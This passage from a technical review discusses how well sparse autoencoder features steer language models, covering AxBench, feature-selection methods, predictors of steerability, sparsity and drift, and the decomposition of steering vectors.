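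Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with features chosen by gradient attribution. This method multiplies a feature's activity by the gradient of the last-layer probe's output, which estimates how much the feature contributes to that output. The chosen features changed the log-odds much more but were slightly less selective. Side effects presumably persisted because the method does not penalise a feature for influencing other concepts too.

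### AxBench and a reply

The best-known comparison of SAE features with other steering methods is *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues. A model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards a concept. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads as fluent text (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

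3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

which is 0 if any rating is 0.

In one test from *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B with a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised drinking responsibly. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. AxBench thus measures how effective steering is and penalises a method for spoiling the answer, but it doesn't measure how selective steering is, because it doesn't test whether the tone, the tense or some other concept also changed.

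Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines steer better than SAEs, and that simply asking for the concept in the prompt works best. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this did not do SAEs justice. They made three main changes:

- **Labels:** the AxBench features had descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users give their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. A feature matches a tag well if it is active on a large share of the words in posts with the tag and rarely in other posts.
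- **Selection:** they kept only tags with at least 50 posts and features with a sufficient output score, then took the 50 best matches from each forum. The SAEs had about 131,000 features.
- **Strength:** they tried 20 strengths for each feature, with 20 instructions at each strength, and used cross-validation to choose the best one.

Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used a single steering strength for all features, but other researchers who use the benchmark say it chose the strength separately for each concept. It's therefore unclear how much the third change matters.

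With these changes, SAE features on several forums scored about the same as the AxBench figure for LoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of added weights. They still scored below prompting, although they nearly matched it on the rating for the concept alone. The method also worked on a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop it, but they did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

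The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it seems, because the LoRA figure comes from the original benchmark, which used other concepts. Some of the improvement must also come from easier concepts, since prompting, which doesn't involve an SAE, scored higher with the new labels than with those from Neuronpedia. The two studies are compatible if AxBench's results apply to typical features with automatic descriptions and the reply's results apply to a small number of well-chosen features. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves regard feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for research than for products.

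When they dropped the output score from their selection, performance fell only modestly, so features chosen just for detecting a topic could usually produce it too. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that detection and control are nearly separate, but the way they measured detection may explain it. A feature that stays active through a whole post about baseball probably represents the topic of the text, whereas one that responds only to the word "pitcher" may have little influence on what the model writes next.

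The judge is another source of error. Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model with a feature for ornithology and asked it about the history of Walt Disney. The model described him as a mousy-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge scored the answer 0 on whether it included the concept.

SAE features have also beaten other methods outside AxBench. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tried to make two reasoning models use a particular strategy, such as going back to correct a mistake. They first discarded over 99% of the features by looking for ones that directly raise the probability of words typical of the strategy. They then tested the remaining few dozen on 50 validation examples and kept the best. The table shows how often judges found that the steered text displayed the strategy more clearly than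 the unsteered text:

| Method | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the probability of typical words | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Inserting an instruction into the reasoning | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Vector from contrasting examples | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Selected SAE feature | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Fang and colleagues attribute their method's lead over contrast vectors to disentanglement. But the method could test several dozen features and keep the best, so selection may account for part of the lead. The judges looked only for the target strategy, so the results don't show whether a feature for one strategy also encouraged others.

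### Can one predict which features will steer well?

Testing how well every feature steers takes a lot of compute, so an indicator that takes less would be useful, and interpretability is an obvious candidate. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each sampled feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. They scored steering with AxBench.

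Across the 90 SAEs, interpretability only weakly predicted how well an SAE steered, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.30. If we pick two of these SAEs at random, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for those with about 50 active features, and disappeared at 520 or more.

Wang and colleagues had more success with a measure based on the model's output. They amplify a feature and record how the average log-probability of the k most likely next tokens changes. Features that change it a lot, in either direction, are candidates for steering. The table gives average steering scores, on the AxBench scale from 0 to 2:

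| Features | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in log-probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table correspond to gains of only 41%, 37% and 13%. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group with the highest steering score, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. Even so, both kinds of selection clearly helped, though the best scores were still low, at 0.4 or less out of 2.

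Interpretability had a correlation of −0.07 with the percentage gain in steering score from selection. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that interpretability is irrelevant or even harmful for the most effective features. But an SAE that steers badly at first has more room for a large percentage gain, so the result doesn't show that interpretable features steer worse.

Another indicator, how crowded a feature's direction is, can be computed from the SAE's weights alone. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measures crowding as the feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours, and compares it with the smallest strength at which the feature raises the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was −0.55 in a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B,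 and close to zero among the features of Qwen3-8B that responded at all. Crowding roughly predicts which features respond first as strength increases, but not how much strength each one needs.

Crowded features are probably easier to steer because their neighbours can add to the effect. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, pushing along one by α also pushes along the other by αc, which strengthens the intended effect if both promote the same behaviour. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of other features. But neighbours that promote something else would cause side effects, so the features that are easiest to steer may be among the least selective. Khan and colleagues raise this possibility but have not yet tested it.

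Feature splitting can also produce crowded neighbourhoods. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) show in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* that this makes it harder to choose which features to steer with. Many methods score features by how differently they respond to examples with and without the target behaviour, then steer with the top 100 or more. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 and replaced the next 50 with random picks from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100.

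Liu and colleagues' method includes a high-scoring feature's nearest neighbours, even if they score lower, and gives less weight to more distant neighbours. It improved success rates in all 24 combinations of model, task and scoring method they tested, but usually only by one or two percentage points. The largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3%, on a task that required avoiding toxic text. They checked that the text remained fluent but did not look for changes in unrelated concepts.

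### Sparse penalties and drift

Sparsity should make steering more selective if it concentrates each change in a few codes. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) tested this on a navigation task in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*. They had a language model read a map of a small grid and write out a path to the goal, and steered it towards a short path, a long one or a safe one that avoids walls. They trained autoencoders on the model's attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

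For each type of path, they average the codes of training examples to get a prototype. Steering then changes the codes in small steps that increase

log [exp(−d_target) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ)],

where dₖ is the squared distance from the current codes to prototype k. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas compared an L1 penalty on the codes, which sets many of them to zero, with an L2 penalty, which makes them small but rarely zero. They defined drift as the change in distance to the prototypes that were not the target. The two kinds of autoencoder moved about equally close to the target, but drift was up to 4.9 times as large with the L2 penalty. L1 had less drift for all three models and all three types of path.

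However, drift is a distance between codes and does not directly measure changes in what the model writes. The same study allows a partial check because it also steered the attention queries directly, without an autoencoder. Compared with that, using sparse codes raised the rate of successful paths by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points and lowered the rate of invalid paths, such as those that pass through walls, by 0.5 to 6.6 points. Sparsity therefore improved the output consistently, but by much less than the drift figures suggest.

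In a second task, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas steered feedback on students' programs towards one of six cognitive levels, such as remembering, analysing or creating. A judge assigned the feedback to the intended level 25% of the time with sparse codes and 21% without them. Random guessing would match the intended level 17% of the time, so neither version offered precise control.

### Splitting a composite steering vector

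The most common alternative to taking a steering vector from an SAE is the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on examples without a property from the average on examples with it. The resulting vector includes everything that distinguishes the two sets. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which a vector for happiness made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. SAE features can have similar side effects. In another case the paper cites, a feature for awareness of gender bias increased age bias.

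Their remedy is to split the composite vector into parts:

1. Pair each activation from the positive examples with the most similar activation from the negative examples, and subtract the second from the first.
2. Train a small SAE on these differences, with only 16 features and about four active at a time. The decoder has no constant term, so each difference becomes a sum of feature directions with non-negative weights.
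3. Steer the model with each direction, and have a language model describe what changed.
4. Keep the directions that have a clear, relevant and distinct effect.

Like an SSAE, this method learns from differences between activations, but it has no identifiability guarantee. Hiramatsu and colleagues say they don't use "disentanglement" in the strict sense.

One test contrasted answers to medical research questions with answers to general instructions. For one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the method found four directions, concerning cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. The composite vector produced a mixture of these topics that varied by instruction.

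Hiramatsu and colleagues measured consistency by steering the answers to 128 instructions, having a language model name the main concept added to each answer, and averaging the similarity of these concepts. In seven of eight combinations of data set, model and layer, the composite vector scored between 0.14 and 0.24, while the separate directions averaged between 0.29 and 0.55. In the eighth, the composite vector was already narrow and scored 0.50, above the directions' average of 0.44.

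Part of this gain comes from the final selection step. When Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same selection to randomly chosen differences, these also became more consistent than the composite vector, though usually less so than the SAE's directions. A direction can also be consistent without being selective, for example if it always adds both medical vocabulary and a formal tone. Different directions did change the text in clearly different ways, but Hiramatsu and colleagues, unlike Mueller and colleagues, did not check a list of other concepts for side effects.
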